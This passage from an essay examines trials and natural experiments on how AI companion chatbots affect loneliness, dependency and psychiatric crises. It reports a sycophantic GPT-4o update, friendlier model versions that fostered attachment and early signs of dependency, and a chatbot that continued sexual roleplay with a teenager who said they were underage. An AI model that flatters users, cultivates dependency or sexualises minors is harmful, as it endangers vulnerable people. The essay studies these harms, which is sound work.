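News reports focused instead on the finding that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which partly accounts for lonelier people choosing to chat more. But a participant whose marriage broke up in the second week would probably have chatted more and also finished the month lonelier, even if the chatbot had helped. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign it, for instance by asking some people to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

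The heaviest user in this trial averaged 28 minutes a day. Bowen Wan, whose family is suing OpenAI over her death, was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week.

### Comparisons with people, journals and word games

Two other trials included groups without a chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Both texting a person and chatting with the AI reduced negative moods, according to a summary by Metko. The students could then continue for another week if they liked, and those with a human partner were more than twice as likely to do so as those with a chatbot.

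In the other trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

Results were more favourable for students who used Replika, a companion app. They were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. But they were following a programme that included psychological assessments and other activities, so conversation with the chatbot may not explain the whole difference.

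### Assigned doses of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a drug trial with several doses. The researchers altered a model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from formal and distant to openly eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They separately randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or politics.

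The friendly versions did not affect emotional health. The difference from the cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This null result is much more informative than the ones above because the narrow interval rules out all but a very small average harm or benefit. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

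Users of the friendly versions did show more attachment. On 100-point scales, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. The effects were strongest at the moderately friendly setting and weaker at the friendliest.

The researchers also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. They expressed the effect of friendliness as a number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups. This number was 23, so one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one. For friendly versions combined with personal topics, it was 11. The pattern is based on trends in people's ratings over four weeks and is not a diagnosis, and nobody knows how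 many of these people would have had trouble stopping.

All of these trials gave chatbots to people who might never have sought one out. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that matters. They asked people whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to spend five minutes talking to one or the other. Only the people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. A trial in the general population averages over many people who don't want a chatbot, so it may miss an effect, good or bad, on those who do. A more relevant trial would recruit people who already want a companion app and make half of them wait for it.

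Shi and colleagues also found that talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had asked for a human. So whether people choose to use an AI depends partly on earlier exposure, and a trial that measures only loneliness after a month would miss the start of a habit.

### Injuries too rare for a trial

None of these trials could have detected the injuries that prompted the lawsuits. The table applies the rule of three to four of them:

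| Trial | People who used a chatbot | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | About 1,800 who finished | 1 in 600 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 1 in 330 |
| Students at UBC | About 100 | 1 in 33 |
| Companion or word games | About 90 | 1 in 30 |

These limits apply to a few weeks of light use. Suppose a chatbot causes psychosis in 1 in 10,000 users a year. A four-week trial of 981 people would produce an average of 0.008 cases, so researchers would have to run it more than 130 times to expect one. Even if chatbots doubled the rate of a more common injury, from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 people a year, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for a full year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

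The people most at risk are the least likely to take part. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average age was 40, and 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper to the MIT trial, participants received $100 for completing the study, but someone in a manic episode is unlikely to fill in questionnaires for a month, even if paid. About 11% of Kirk's participants dropped out. Anyone the AI had made seriously ill would probably be among them, so a trial looking for severe harm has to follow up the people who leave.

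No ethics committee should let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of encouraging suicide. But trials with patients are possible when they are likely to benefit and someone monitors them. Refractor's *AI in Health* describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for people with mental illness. The researchers gave it to 106 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder, and a control group with the same conditions got it four weeks later. Reiter cites a trial in which 100 patients used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment while physicians monitored the sessions. The physicians never had to stop a session, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error.

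Having a doctor read a chatbot's conversations as they happen protects the patients in a trial, but it also changes what the trial can find. The results may not show how the same chatbot affects someone who uses it alone, such as a person who can't sleep at night.

### The weekend of the flattering update

Researchers can sometimes learn about cause without exposing anyone to a new risk, because companies change their products anyway. Epidemiologists use the term "natural experiment" for an outside event that alters some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. It resembles dechallenge, the withdrawal of a suspected cause from one patient, but involves thousands or millions of people. It works best when a company releases a change in stages. If users in half the country get an update in March and the rest get it in May, researchers can compare how the two halves changed in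 April, and the effects of seasons and news stories will mostly cancel out.

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update to everyone over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24, 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the chatbot's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. Most users had the new version for three or four days, too short for a delusion that takes weeks to form, and no group kept the old one for comparison.

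Sudden crises might still have been detectable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them had a psychiatric emergency in a year, about 55,000 would have one in any four days, and an increase of little more than 1% over the previous week would exceed chance variation. The previous weekend was Easter, so a careful analyst would want several more weeks for comparison. The analysis would have required dated emergency records for ChatGPT users from before, during and after the update, which no published study appears to have used.

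OpenAI had run a randomised experiment, called an A/B test, before the release. It gave the new version to some users and compared them with users of the old one, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The results were good, and the company released the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The test was well designed to show the update's effects on the outcomes it measured, but those outcomes had little to do with health.

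Kirk's trial suggests why early ratings mislead. People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

The public data on the flattery are also opinions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of it and found serious concern in about 9.5% and positive feelings in about 10%.

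A better opportunity came that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. After complaints, it soon brought the old model back, but only for paying users (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Researchers could have compared how the health of paying and non-paying users changed over the following months. They would have had to classify users by whether they were paying before August, since those most attached to GPT-4o could subscribe to get it back.

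### Character.AI's ban on minors

In October 2025 Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations. It first limited them to two hours a day, Do, Yuan and colleagues report in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026). The full ban took effect on November 25, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026).

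An age limit creates a comparison group, because 18-year-olds kept their access and lived through the same winter. Suppose researchers could follow 100,000 users aged 16 and 100,000 aged 18, and each group had 500 emergency visits for self-harm in the year before the ban. By chance, the change in one group could easily differ from the change in the other by almost 90 visits. If the ban prevented a fifth of the younger group's visits, or 100, the effect would just be detectable. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* points out that users can easily sign up with a false age. If half of the 16-year-olds had done so and kept chatting, the ban would prevent only 50 visits, and the study would probably miss the effect.

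Researchers would therefore have needed true ages, perhaps from medical records, and records of hours of use and emergency visits from well before the October announcement until at least a year after the ban. Again, no published study appears to have collected this data.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a teenager who said that a companion app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out. Another teenager had told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued a sexual roleplay anyway. A ban might harm the first teenager and protect the second, and finding out which effect is larger would require data on outcomes for teenagers as a group.

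Do and colleagues come closest to providing outcome data. They compiled 30 changes to AI companions, including the GPT-4o update, its later withdrawal and Character.AI's ban, and measured reactions to 19 of them on Reddit. Software classified 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as controls. After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, although the 95% interval was consistent with no change. This increase was larger when a change removed or restricted something that users relied on for their relationship with the companion.

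These changes were measured in posts, and the mix of people posting may also have changed. If contented users posted nothing that week and upset users posted a lot, the share of distressed posts would rise even if nobody's health got worse. The researchers also included most events only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly.

Even so, the study exposes a weakness in removing a product to test whether it causes harm. Someone who gets worse after losing a chatbot may have been better off with it, or may be going through something like a withdrawal reaction to a product that was harming them. Patients who abruptly stop taking sedatives can also get worse at first. Two weeks of data can't separate these explanations, but a year of data might.

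### A trial that a company and a health agency could run

A company could avoid most of these problems by randomising the timing of a change it already wants to make. Suppose it has built a safeguard that interrupts conversations after several hours at night, but does not know whether this prevents crises or merely annoys people. It could randomly assign half of the participating users to get the safeguard in January and the other half to get it in April. Other updates would reach both groups at the same time, so for three months the safeguard would be the only systematic difference between them.

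The health agency would supply the outcome data. Before the lottery, the agency and the company would publicly list the outcomes they planned to count, such as emergency visits for self-harm, admissions for psychosis or mania, and deaths. A third party would then match users to hospital records and remove their names. An independent board could check the data during the trial and stop it early if the results crossed the stricter thresholds that repeated testing requires. Statisticians with no ties to the company would analyse the file and publish the result whatever it was. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, by contrast, four of the 11 authors worked for OpenAI.

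If 1% of users have a psychiatric emergency in a year, a trial with a million people in each group would have about 2,500 emergencies per group in three months. It would then have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% reduction. With 200,000 people in each group, the reduction would have to be about 18% for the same chance of detection. The larger trial's two million people would be a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, but about a thousand times as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited.

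The statisticians would have to count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, including people who switched the safeguard off or left. If they compared only those who kept it on, the comparison would again depend on people's own choices.

Randomly delaying a safeguard is acceptable only while there is real doubt about whether it works. If the company already had good evidence that the safeguard saves lives, it could not defend withholding it from a million people until April. It could still randomise the order of release if it needed several weeks to reach everyone anyway.

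Consent is a harder problem than in an A/B test because the trial uses medical records. The MIT and OpenAI researchers set a precedent, though with fewer than a thousand people, by obtaining ethics approval and explicit consent to analyse individual data. Holding the lottery after people consent keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but the result may not apply to people who are too suspicious to sign up.

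Some users whom the safeguard interrupts at two in the morning will open a rival chatbot. The trial would then correctly measure the effect of one company acting alone, but underestimate the effect of requiring every company to add the same safeguard. To show how common switching is, a sample of participants could share their phones' records of time spent in each app.

The largest obstacle may be that companies have little reason to take part. Reiter notes that they treat data on use as commercially sensitive. A trial showing that the safeguard worked would also show that the product had been hurting people without it, and injured users could use that evidence in lawsuits. The maker of RotaShield had to fund a safety study as a condition of its licence. A general-purpose chatbot ordinarily needs no licence, so a health agency that wanted such a trial would have to persuade the company or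 get new legal powers.
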